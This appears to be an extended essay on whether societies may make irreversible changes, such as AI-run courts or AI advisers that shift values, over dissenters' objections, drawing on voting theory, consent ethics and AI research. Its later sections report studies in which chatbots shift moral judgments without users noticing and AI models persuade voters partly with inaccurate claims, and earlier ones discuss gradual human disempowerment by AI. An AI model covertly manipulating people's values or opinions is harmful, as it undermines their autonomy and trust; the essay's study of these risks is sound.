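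The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or very large. Zhou's main concern is that the patients in the two periods differed and statistical adjustment may not have removed all the difference. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had weakened doctors' skills. It also noted that the season or a general trend might explain the fall.

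A newer trial, by contrast, found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

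Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unassisted work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, which makes a modest change hard to detect.

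If skills return this easily, a country could switch back from AI without much trouble, as long as it still had people who had once learned the work. Neither study can show what happens when a generation never learns it. In version C, the bigger danger is that judges retire and nobody replaces them. With careers of 35 years and retirements spread evenly, 57% of the judges would have retired after twenty years, and the youngest of the rest would have fifteen years left. The country would also have lost most of the people who could teach new judges.

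Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that the loss of human expertise can become irreversible past a threshold. Institutions that treat human judgement as slow and expensive use it less, so their experts leave or move to other work. Once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would mean years of spending on people who perform worse than the AI, and no institution acting sensibly by its own standards would pay for that. People could still vote and hold office, but they would no longer know enough to challenge the AI's decisions.

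In Sahoo's computer simulation, human capacity crosses the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Measures that help people contest decisions and make institutions attend to high-impact problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. No country has been through anything similar that could confirm these numbers, and Tran finds that international AI indicators largely don't measure whether institutions can correct their decisions or leave a system. The mechanism is still plausible, so the timing of reviews matters. If the threshold were at 18 years, a review in year 25 would come too late, however fair it was.

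Sahoo proposes accepting some inefficiency on purpose, with protected budgets for long-term institutions and some decisions that people must make themselves. In version C, human judges might hear 5% of all cases, chosen by lot. This would keep the judges in practice, give them a reason to train successors and show how their rulings compared with the administration's, but it would be unfair to the people whose cases took longer. The country could instead ask for volunteers, and many of the 2 million would presumably prefer a human judge. Exempting dissenters would then also preserve the skills everyone else would need if the change went badly.

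### Finding judges whom the change has not altered

The same approach is less useful in version B, where going back requires people who can still assess the old values fairly. Those who had never used an adviser would mostly be dissenters who opposed the shift from the start. A random sample of adults who agreed to avoid the advisers for twenty years would allow a fairer comparison. But they would give up something useful, and they would still have friends and colleagues who used the advisers every day.

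The country could also decide in advance what would count as a bad outcome, for example by requiring a review if the share of elderly people who see a relative every week falls below half. People whose values had changed could then no longer redefine failure without anyone noticing. But this could tie a society to standards it has good reason to abandon. Sahoo warns that AI systems built around the values of 2026 could work against what people have come to want by 2050. It therefore seems better for such a test to trigger a review than to reverse the change automatically. Even so, a later majority could review the drop in family visits and sincerely see no problem.

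### People who die waiting

Caution can also cause irreversible losses, so people who ask for a delay have to take into account what the delay would destroy. In Sunstein's example of climate policy, cutting fossil fuels may lead a country to build nuclear plants with permanent risks, and money spent on new equipment can't be recovered even if climate change turns out to be a small threat.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this argument to superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. Bostrom compares building one to operating on a heart patient who will die without surgery and might die during it, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

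His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If ageing no longer raised the risk of death and everyone faced the risk of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If survivors gained only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

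When Bostrom then allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting becomes worthwhile in many cases, but usually for less than ten years, because people continue to die in the meantime. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The model covers only people alive now, and in the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he cautions that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as supporting the acceleration of AI, which Haggstrom calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He thinks the race toward superintelligence threatens his own chances of reaching 65.

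The argument is strong against anyone who treats delay as harmless. How far it applies to the 2 million depends on the change. Better memories and new values would save few lives directly, so the argument gives little support to versions A and B. Version C might prevent some murders. For superintelligence the possible benefit is enormous, but the comparison with surgery leaves out the dissenters. A heart patient decides about their own body, whereas 8 million people who chose this operation would also be choosing it for 2 million who had refused. People's reasons would also differ. Someone of 85 might be unable to wait ten years for a safer procedure, while someone of 20 probably could. The model also counts years of life, so it leaves out anyone who would accept a shorter life to keep a government they can remove.

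A change can also be kept reversible without being delayed. France can start burying waste in 2050 and still be able to retrieve it in 2100. Version C could begin next year if trained judges and a binding later vote stayed in place. That would cost the judges' salaries, but nobody would have to die waiting. The objection is much harder to answer when no reversible version exists, as with the surgery in version A or a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Then delay may be the only protection, and people have to weigh the lives lost while waiting against the risk that the delay removes.

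### People who have built their lives on the change

Reversal can also wrong people. If a later parliament could undo the enhancement in version A, forcing reversal on 8 million people would violate their bodily autonomy as badly as compulsory enhancement would have violated the dissenters'. Parliament could rightly close the clinics to new patients and offer reversal to anyone who wanted it, but no more. Similarly, in version B, using advisers to push 8 million people back to their former values would repeat what the dissenters objected to. A decent reversal would stop the advisers from pushing people and let them change, or not, in their own time.

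In version C, people would have married, divorced, bought houses and gone to prison under the administration's rulings. Cancelling all those rulings would cause chaos. Canada's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1985, when it found that nearly a century of Manitoba's laws were invalid because the province had passed them only in English, although its constitution required French as well. The court kept the laws in force for as long as the province needed to translate and re-enact them. The French-speaking minority won its case, and existing marriages and mortgages remained valid. A country that left version C could likewise let old rulings stand, apart from those it had particular reason to reopen, and send new disputes to human judges.

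Reversal may also harm people who had no part in the original decision. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the commission that evaluates French research on nuclear waste, told the parliamentary office that any decision to retrieve waste packages needs a justification, partly because handling them exposes people to radiation. Workers would receive that dose even if a later generation had every right to change its mind about Cigéo.

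Advance notice weakens some of these complaints. A tenant who signs a ten-year lease can't complain of betrayal when it ends, and a business that knew version C would face a vote after ten years could plan for both results. Holding the first review early, before many people depend on the change, also helps, although there will be less evidence by then. Notice doesn't help children. Someone born in the third year of version C would be 22 at a review in year 25. She would have agreed to neither the change nor the review date, and the courts the dissenters wanted back would be as unfamiliar to her as the AI administration once was to them.

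## Voting rules for decisions that cannot be undone

A country that can't make a change reversible can still make it harder to approve. The usual argument for doing so is the option value of waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed this idea in 1974 for a single planner deciding, for example, whether to build on wild land. Voting complicates the argument because anyone who votes to wait has to share the later decision with everyone else.

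### What waiting is worth to one decision-maker

Suppose a planner could adopt version C, the AI administration, now or in ten years. It would be worth +2 in the first decade and either +6 or −6, with equal odds, in the second. By the second decade, the planner would know which.

Adopting now is worth 2 on average, because the two possible outcomes of the second decade cancel out. Waiting gives up the 2 but lets the planner adopt only if the second decade is worth +6. That has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 3 on average and is the better choice. If the planner could later drop the administration without loss, adopting now would be best, at 2 + 3 = 5. The 3 is the option value, which a permanent change eliminates. The planner should adopt a permanent change at once only if the first decade would bring more than 3.

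The example assumes that the information arrives whether or not the country acts. If the only way to find out how AI courts perform over a decade were to use them, the planner would learn nothing by waiting, so waiting would be worth 0. A trial in one city, or another country's experience, could supply the missing information.

### Why a group can do worse by waiting

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a similar choice made by a group. In their main example, voters decide on a project that could run for up to two periods. In each period it runs, every voter pays a cost between 0 and 1 and has an even chance of receiving 1. At first, voters know only whether they would win or lose in the first period. If they adopt the project at once, it runs for both periods. Otherwise, they learn whether they would win or lose in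 the second period and vote again. The group must set one threshold for both votes before it knows the cost, and every cost is equally likely.

If the group could vote only once, simple majority would be the best rule. With the option to wait, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, and simple majority becomes the worst rule, even worse than unanimity.

A low threshold distorts how people vote in the first period. Suppose a bad project has a cost of 0.8 and the electorate is very large. A voter who would win in the first period gains 0.2 and can expect to lose 0.3 in the second, for a total of −0.1, so she would rather it never passed. But under simple majority, the project has about a 50% chance of passing next time, when she may be a loser. Waiting is worth −0.15 to her, which is worse than −0.1, so she votes for a project she expects to harm her. Under a two-thirds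 rule, the project would almost certainly fail next time, so waiting is worth about 0 and she votes no.

The same thing happens in reverse with a good project. A first-period loser would give up 0.2 now and expect to gain 0.3 later, so adoption is worth 0.1 to her. Under simple majority she still votes no, because waiting is worth 0.15. Under a two-thirds rule waiting is worth almost nothing, so she votes yes and the project passes unanimously. Higher thresholds also stop some projects that would do more good than harm, so the best threshold is not higher still.

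An extra chance to decide can't hurt someone deciding alone, who can ignore it, but it can hurt a voter, who can't make other voters ignore it. A project with a cost above 0.75 would never pass in a single final vote, because even the winners would expect to lose overall, but a second vote gives it another chance. Messner and Polborn prove that, with more than five voters, the option to wait, even with the best fixed threshold, leaves people worse off on average than one final vote by simple majority. The harm disappears if the threshold can rise between votes, for example from simple majority to unanimity. Messner and Polborn think this would rarely work in practice, because supporters could present the old project as a new one.

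Messner and Polborn's argument supports high thresholds for decisions with uncertain effects, whether or not anyone can reverse them, so it is weaker support for treating irreversible changes differently than it seems. They also consider projects that the group might be able to end at no cost. Even when the chance of this is as high as 50%, the best threshold stays between 7/11 and 3/4. They assume that ending a project takes the same supermajority as starting one, so early decisions tend to last anyway.

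### Brexit and the vote that only one side can win for good

Irreversibility matters more in *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar 2021), which models decisions like Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A country that stays can vote again later, but leaving is permanent, or at least lasts a generation. In each period, staying gives everyone a payoff of ½, while leaving gives 1 to some people and 0 to the rest. The share who would gain by leaving changes with events such as a recession or a refugee crisis.

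If the country could rejoin whenever it liked, it would do best to leave whenever more than half of its people would gain that period. Because it can't, Moldovanu and Rosar show that the share of winners has to reach a higher cutoff:

p* = ½ + option value

The option value is what people can expect to gain later from still having the choice. Suppose the share of winners is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If next period's share is below p*, staying will be the better choice, by the difference between p* and that share. Averaged over all possible shares, this gain is p*²/2. People also care less about the next period than about this one, so the gain has to be multiplied by a discount factor d, which is below 1. This gives p* = ½ + d × p*²/2, and the solution is

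p* = (1 − √(1 − d)) / d

The cutoff is about 59% if d is 0.5, 76% if it is 0.9 and 91% if it is 0.99. In the country of 10 million, 80% would be enough as long as d was below about 0.94.

The cutoff also depends on how quickly circumstances change. If people value benefits next year at 90% of the same benefits this year, the cutoff is 76% when the share of winners changes every year, but only about 55% when it changes once a decade. If the share never changed, the country would learn nothing by waiting, and a bare majority would be enough. Leave won 52% of the vote in Britain's 2016 referendum, which meets only the bare-majority cutoff. That doesn't prove Britain chose wrongly, since nobody knows how the share of winners would have changed, and votes are only a rough guide to who gains.

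Another danger of a low threshold is that people may vote to leave because they expect others to. Suppose that in 40% of years, 60% of people would gain by being outside, and in the other years only 25% would. On average 39% gain, so a typical person loses 0.11 a year by being outside. If d is 0.9, the future losses add up to 0.99. People who would benefit this year would each gain only 0.5 by leaving now, so even they would rather stay for good.

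But suppose everyone expects others to vote according to this year's interests. The country would then leave the next time 60% stood to gain, so staying this year would save each person only about 0.29 in future losses. That is less than 0.5, so this year's winners vote to leave, and the expectation comes true. A two-thirds rule prevents this because 60% of voters can't take the country out, so nobody has a reason to expect that they will.

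Moldovanu and Rosar also study a two-sided rule, under which either option wins permanently if it reaches a set threshold, and otherwise the country votes again. They take the idea from Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, who said before the referendum that a 52–48 defeat would be "unfinished business by a long way" but that a two-thirds win for Remain would end the matter. With a threshold of 60%, the actual result would have led to another vote.

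In the example above, people would make staying permanent in the first year when only 25% stood to gain by leaving. Staying this year would then save each person at least 0.67, which is more than 0.5, so the winners would no longer vote to leave. If never leaving is the best policy and people care enough about the future, this approach works whatever the exact threshold. But it requires a way to make a no vote permanent, and few parliaments can bind their successors. In version C, a permanent no would also stop later generations from adopting an AI administration that had become much safer.

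According to both models, setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, the loss from a low threshold can grow without limit as people care more about the future. Where leaving is usually the better choice, the loss from a high threshold stays below what one winner gets from a single period outside. It stays limited because some current losers will vote to leave, expecting to be winners later. Someone with a settled objection would never vote to leave, so in practice a very high threshold could delay a good change indefinitely.

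### Dissenters who already know what they want

In these models, this year's loser may be next year's winner. Moldovanu and Rosar's model also assumes that a loser loses as much as a winner gains. If each loser instead lost five times what each winner gained, even a reversible change would need the support of five sixths of voters, or 83%, to break even. If the change were permanent and support were again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, no level of support would justify it when the discount factor d was above one third. Even if everyone stood to win this year, they would expect losses in later years to outweigh their gains. The assumption of equal stakes can therefore matter more than the discount factor.

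The models also offer little to dissenters whose views are fixed. If nobody's position ever changes and the stakes are equal, both pairs of economists find that simple majority is best, because nobody will learn anything new about their own interests. They disagree about cases where preferences are only partly stable. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold falls as preferences become more stable, while Moldovanu and Rosar find that supermajorities can become more important, because people who win now and expect to keep winning are keener to leave.

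Someone who has always known she would refuse the change therefore can't rely on this kind of option value. By waiting, the country may still learn that an AI administration is dangerous, but she won't learn anything about what she wants. She needs a rule that protects her even if everyone already knows what they want.

### A veto over part of the menu

A rule that Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose would give minorities a limited veto. Each voter ranks the options on a menu and marks the ones she could accept. The rule removes some options, and people choose among the rest later by other means. Under this rule, the Disapproval Veto Core, a group blocks an option if it meets two conditions:

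- Every member finds the option unacceptable.
- The options that every member prefers to it make up more than 1 − *s* of the menu, where *s* is the group's share of all voters.

The economist Hervé Moulin developed the basic idea in 1981, proposing that a group with a fifth of the votes should be able to veto about a fifth of the options. Dong and colleagues added the condition about acceptability. Without that condition, Moulin's rule can reject options that nearly everyone accepts and keep an option that nobody accepts.

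The 2 million dissenters are 20% of adults, so they can block an option only if they prefer more than 80% of the options to it. In a yes/no vote, they prefer one option out of two, or 50%, to the change, so they can't block it. With five options, they prefer four to the one they like least, which is exactly 80% and still not enough. With six, they prefer five, or 83%, so they can block the one they like least.

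The country could, for example, vote on these six options for its courts and legislature:

1. Keep them as they are.
2. Let AI advise judges.
3. Let AI settle small claims, with a right of appeal.
4. Adopt the AI administration but hold a binding vote on it after ten years.
5. Adopt it but require a new authorisation every year.
6. Adopt it permanently.

If all 2 million rank the last option lowest and find it unacceptable, they block it. The 8 million could still have an AI administration under the fourth or fifth option. The same dissenters would lose a yes/no vote on permanent adoption, so the outcome depends heavily on who chooses the options on the ballot.

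Supporters could exploit this by adding a near-copy of the permanent option under a different name. The menu would then have seven options, and the dissenters would prefer five of them, or 71%, to either permanent version. If they didn't care which of the two they got, they could block neither. If they all ranked the same copy last, they could block that one but not the other.

Dissenters could use the same trick to block the change, turning a yes/no vote into a six-option menu by adding four trivial variations on the present courts. An independent body would therefore have to merge near-copies before the vote, and both sides would try to influence it. Dong and colleagues also allow menus in which the options are points in a space. The axes might be the share of cases that AI decides and the number of years between votes. A group's power then depends on the volume of the region it prefers,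 so adding copies doesn't increase it. But someone has to choose the axes and their scales. For example, a scale that gave the step from one year to two as much room as the step from ten to twenty would make short gaps between votes a larger part of the menu, which could change which options each group can block.

Unlike majority rule, the plain veto core can let through options that most people reject. If every opponent dislikes a different set of options, there may be no group that agrees on enough better ones to block anything. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve of the option instead of by the whole electorate. The 2 million would have a blocking power of 2/8, or 25%, against an option that the other 8 million approved. They would need to prefer more than 75% of the menu to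 that option, so five options would be enough.

The table shows how large a group has to be to block its worst option if everyone outside the group approves of that option.

| Options on the menu | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% | more than 33.3% |
| 4 | more than 25% | more than 20% |
| 5 | more than 20% | more than 16.7% |
| 6 | more than 16.7% | more than 14.3% |

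In a yes/no vote, the approval-weighted version therefore works much like a two-thirds rule, except that it doesn't favour the status quo. If 60% accept only the change and 40% accept only the present courts, each side blocks the other's option and no options remain. The country would then need a third option, and the old courts would presumably stay open in the meantime.

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets, including election surveys, choices about who should receive a kidney, and people's rankings of AI answers to ethical questions. A rule that accepted anything with majority approval let through at least one option that the veto core would have blocked in 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. The plain veto core let through options that most people disapproved of in 52 of the AI cases and in every election and kidney case. The approval-weighted version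 avoided both problems, as its definition guarantees.

The failures of the other rules were common in these data. However, none of the tests involved a permanent change to a society, and the analysis assumes that people answer honestly. A dissenter who would accept a binding vote after ten years might still mark that option unacceptable to try to block it.

### Thresholds in real referendums

Real referendums usually offer two options, so the practical question is how many votes a change should need. Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, argue that binding votes on constitutional questions should need more than a simple majority. Voters can remove a government that breaks its promises but get no regular chance to reconsider a referendum. Elections can also produce coalitions and divided parliaments, whereas one side wins a referendum outright.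 Qvortrup and Trueblood think a minimum turnout is always defensible, and that deeply divided societies may also need a majority in each community.

One answer to the worry that high thresholds would stop all change comes from Switzerland, where constitutional changes need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015, 228 failed, but only nine of those failed because of the double majority. These figures don't settle the matter, since governments may not have proposed changes they expected to fail in the cantons.

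British Columbia is a better test. In 2005, 57% of its voters supported a new electoral system, but the law required 60%, so the proposal failed. Qvortrup and Trueblood say the province managed the consequences. When it voted on the same system again in 2009, support had fallen to 39%. The question's wording and the campaign were different the second time, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Still, they show how far support for a constitutional change can move in four years, which the 2005 vote alone could not have revealed.

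The British government set no special threshold for the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. Qvortrup and Trueblood think a threshold might have given the result more authority and avoided years of argument. It probably would have if Leave had won 65% of the vote. But if Leave had won 52% and fallen short of a 60% threshold, the argument might have been even worse. Agreeing on the rule beforehand, as Montenegro did when it required 55% for independence in 2006, would have helped. Qvortrup and Trueblood consider a dispute over what counts as a majority, such as the one about Quebec, more dangerous than a proposal's failure to meet a clear rule.

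They direct much of their argument against the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, whose 2007 guidelines advised against such requirements. The Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) has since narrowed the dispute. The Commission still advises against a minimum turnout, and generally against requiring a minimum share of registered voters to vote yes. But it now accepts a minimum yes share, or a special majority, for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, which would certainly include Version C.

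The main remaining disagreement is over turnout requirements, and the Venice Commission has the better argument. Suppose 48% of registered voters support a change, 5% oppose it and 47% don't intend to vote. If the change can pass only when at least half of registered voters take part, the 5% can defeat it by staying at home. Qvortrup and Trueblood reply that abstaining and voting no have different political meanings, which is true but doesn't remove opponents' incentive to abstain. Requiring yes votes from, say, 40% of registered voters would avoid the problem, because opponents would gain nothing by staying away.

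Without a minimum turnout, a small share of registered voters can change a constitution, as happened in Serbia in January 2022. The Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework* records that 60.24% voted for new constitutional rules on judges, on a turnout of 30.65%. About 18% of registered voters therefore approved the change. The result was valid because Serbia had dropped its turnout requirement on the Commission's advice. A later parliament could propose changing the rules back. But if a vote to replace the courts permanently passed with 18%, nobody could find out afterwards what the other 82% would have wanted.

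### Is every threshold arbitrary?

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many* (2013), objects that the arguments for supermajorities never justify a particular number. An argument for 60% would probably support two thirds or three quarters about as well. A group that loses with 62% of the vote can therefore ask why the threshold was not 60%, and may get no good answer. Qvortrup and Trueblood accept that the number is indeterminate but reply that it can depend on context, in particular on what each group needs for equal standing in society. Their reply explains why the threshold may vary but doesn't help anyone choose one.

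In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) attribute the arbitrariness of most supermajority rules to the advantage they give the status quo. Moldovanu and Rosar's two-sided rule removes this advantage by requiring the same supermajority for either option, but it leaves many votes undecided. Goodin and List prove that a voting rule can have at most two of these properties: treating both options alike, declaring a tie only when the votes are equal, and giving minorities a veto over either result. Simple majority lacks the veto, an ordinary supermajority rule favours one option, and the two-sided rule declares ties even when the votes are unequal.

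An undecided vote also has consequences, because the old courts stay open in the meantime. Goodin and List suggest that lower levels of government could decide questions that a national vote leaves unsettled. This would help with version C only if regions could run separate courts.

They also say that anyone who wants to favour one option has to justify it. Criminal trials, for instance, favour acquittal because most people think convicting someone innocent is worse than freeing someone guilty. Irreversibility is a similar reason to favour "no" in version C, since voters can reverse a mistaken "no" at the next vote but can never reverse a mistaken "yes". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has also proposed that blocking an action should need less agreement than taking it. Irreversibility is a weaker reason when waiting also causes deaths.

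However, the comparison with a trial doesn't support a particular percentage. Goodin and List consider voters who answer a factual question independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right and both answers are equally likely beforehand, then by their formula a lead of only 74 votes is enough to be 95% sure of the answer, even with 10 million voters. A lead of 6 million would be overwhelming evidence if people judged independently, but perhaps weak evidence if they had all consulted the same few AI advisers. The size of the lead also doesn't measure how much the losing side stands to lose.

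Schwartzberg is therefore right that no formula yields a single correct number. The cutoff of 76% in Moldovanu and Rosar's model falls to 59% if people care less about the future and rises to 91% if they care more, and nobody can measure precisely how much they care. But half is also a choice, and it is hard to defend for a permanent change, when the two mistakes are so unequal. A country could reasonably pick two thirds or three quarters, as long as it did so before anyone knew how the vote would go. It would also have to require the same majority to lower the threshold. Otherwise 51% could vote to reduce it to half and then adopt the permanent change.

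## Consent when the change alters minds, or when AI helped win the vote

A proposal can meet a two-thirds or three-quarters threshold even if the people who voted for it didn't understand what they were agreeing to, or an AI talked them into it.

Medical ethics has the most detailed account of when consent is valid. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) lists three conditions that bioethicists have worked out since the 1970s: the person must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. European data protection law adds that people must be able to withdraw consent at any time. Valid consent makes permissible what would otherwise violate someone's rights. In an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a dentist may pull an infected tooth because the patient has agreed to it.

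The 8 million supporters can consent only for themselves, so overriding the other 2 million needs a separate justification. The four conditions still help us judge the supporters' consent. In version A they determine whether a surgeon may operate, and in versions B and C they help show whether an 80% vote reflects what people want.

### Which condition each version strains

In version A, the brain enhancement, patients can't withdraw after the operation, so the other conditions matter more. Most adults have the capacity to decide, and the choice is voluntary unless the job market leaves them little alternative. The difficult condition is information. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) describes a 55-year-old whose surgeons removed a cancer from the mouth and rebuilt the area with skin from the forearm. The surgeons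 had explained in depth how this would affect eating and speaking, and had answered the patient's questions. Six months later the patient felt disappointed and resentful. The patient agreed that the surgeons had explained what to expect, but struggled to put the unhappiness into words.

In Version B, where AI advisers gradually shift people's values, capacity is the element of consent most in doubt, because the advisers also alter people's judgement. People also may not know what they are agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin, writing about personal data, observe that people consent once to AI systems that developers keep retraining. Someone who agreed to take advice in year 1 may be talking to a very different adviser in year 15.

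Version C, the AI administration, takes the power to withdraw away from all 10 million adults. It also makes informed consent harder, since nobody has lived under such a government long enough to describe it.

### Choosing a life that changes one's values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't meet the information condition in the usual way. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like before having it, as with seeing colour for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about. Paul's main example of both is having a first child.

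Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Someone considering the enhancement can look up the probabilities, but she doesn't know what value to give to living with the new mind. The enhancement may also change her values. Suppose she now rates a life full of music at 10 and a life full of study at 2, and the procedure would reverse those ratings. She should refuse the procedure and keep the music if she goes by her present values, but have the procedure if she goes by her later ones. The theory doesn't specify which values she should use. Sebo and Paul (2019) raise the same problem in *Effective altruism and transformative experience* when they ask whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences a person has beforehand.

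Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon think this works for a first skydive, because people know whether they have enjoyed new things. They don't think it works when the experience may change how much a person values everything else, including novelty.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can draw on babysitting to imagine being a parent. Other critics say people can estimate a range of possible values and choose under uncertainty, as they often do.

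In version A, a hesitant person could also ask earlier patients, but the philosopher Sarah Moss explains why their answers might mislead. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding the birth miraculous. The first people to have the enhancement would probably be unusually keen on it, so their reports might be weak evidence of how a reluctant patient would feel.

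If Paul's argument ruled out valid consent, nobody could consent to having a child, which is hard to believe. A more modest conclusion is that facts can only partly guide the choice, and the rest is a gamble with one's own values. An adult may take that gamble, but that is a poor reason for 8 million people to take it for someone else. The argument also applies to dissenters, who know no more about enhanced life than supporters do, so they can say they don't want to find out what it is like, but not that they know they would hate it.

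The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further and argues that some enhancements are imprudent even for people who want them. As *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) summarizes his view, an enhancement is moderate if it takes people up to or just past the present human limit, and radical if it takes them far beyond it. Agar thinks radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, so that their past selves would in effect die. They might also acquire a higher moral status and treat ordinary humans as humans now treat animals. Unenhanced scientists would have to accept discoveries they could not understand. People might come to like these results once they had changed, but Agar holds that they should decide by the values they have now.

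Brennan replies that people could reach the same point through many moderate steps, each of which became normal before the next began, so no one would experience a radical change. This may solve Agar's problem, but it closely resembles what the dissenters fear in version B. The Stanford entry describes how love can transform people in the same gradual way. Coffee with a new acquaintance changes little, and neither does dinner, but decades later the couple have changed in ways they could not have imagined at the start. People can consent to every step without considering where the steps lead. A country that adopted Brennan's method would therefore need to ask now and then about the whole path as well as the next step.

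### When the procedure produces the approval

Supporters may think later approval answers these worries, because if nearly everyone is glad afterwards, it may not matter that they couldn't fully understand the change beforehand.

The strength of approval as evidence depends on what causes it. Suppose 90% of patients approve of a memory operation if it helped them and 30% approve if it didn't. Approval is then three times as likely after a success as after a failure, so it is fairly good evidence that the operation worked. Now suppose the operation also acts on the brain's reward system, so that 99% of patients approve whether or not their memory improved. The clinic could truthfully advertise 99% approval, but nobody could tell from that figure whether the operation worked.

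Approving of a change afterward, even for good reasons, doesn't make up for not having consented to it. The patient with the rebuilt mouth came to resent the operation, but the surgeons had not wronged the patient, because the patient had agreed to it. If later regret doesn't cancel consent, it is hard to see how later gratitude could replace consent that was never given.

Another of Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon's cases makes this harder to accept. A 57-year-old with burns over 65% of the body began refusing treatment, including basic care such as dressing changes, although staff warned that this would probably be fatal. The patient didn't want to die, and psychiatrists found no sign of suicidal intent. At a late stage the patient regretted refusing, and then died of infection. If the doctors had forced treatment, the patient might well have thanked them sincerely. Some people will conclude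 that the doctors should have forced it. But the thanks would have come from a wish to live that the patient already had, whereas in version B the advisers would create the values behind the approval.

Some approvals that rest on new values should still count. A man who gives up a racial prejudice may be right to welcome the change, though he would have hated the idea before. It is more useful to ask whether the process that changed him could just as easily have led him to the opposite view.

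Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot did shift moral judgments in both directions. They asked 53 young adults to rate wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice its influence.

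The study is small. Ratings near the ends of a scale also tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction, so the drift could explain the result. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. If the result holds up, AI can make the same people more lenient about one wrong and stricter about another, and their agreement afterwards would mostly reflect the chatbot's instructions.

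### How far AI moves political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a persuasive conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. A month after one set of conversations, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

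The AI models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive combinations produced inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with 16% on average. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, also said that lies were not more compelling than truth in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

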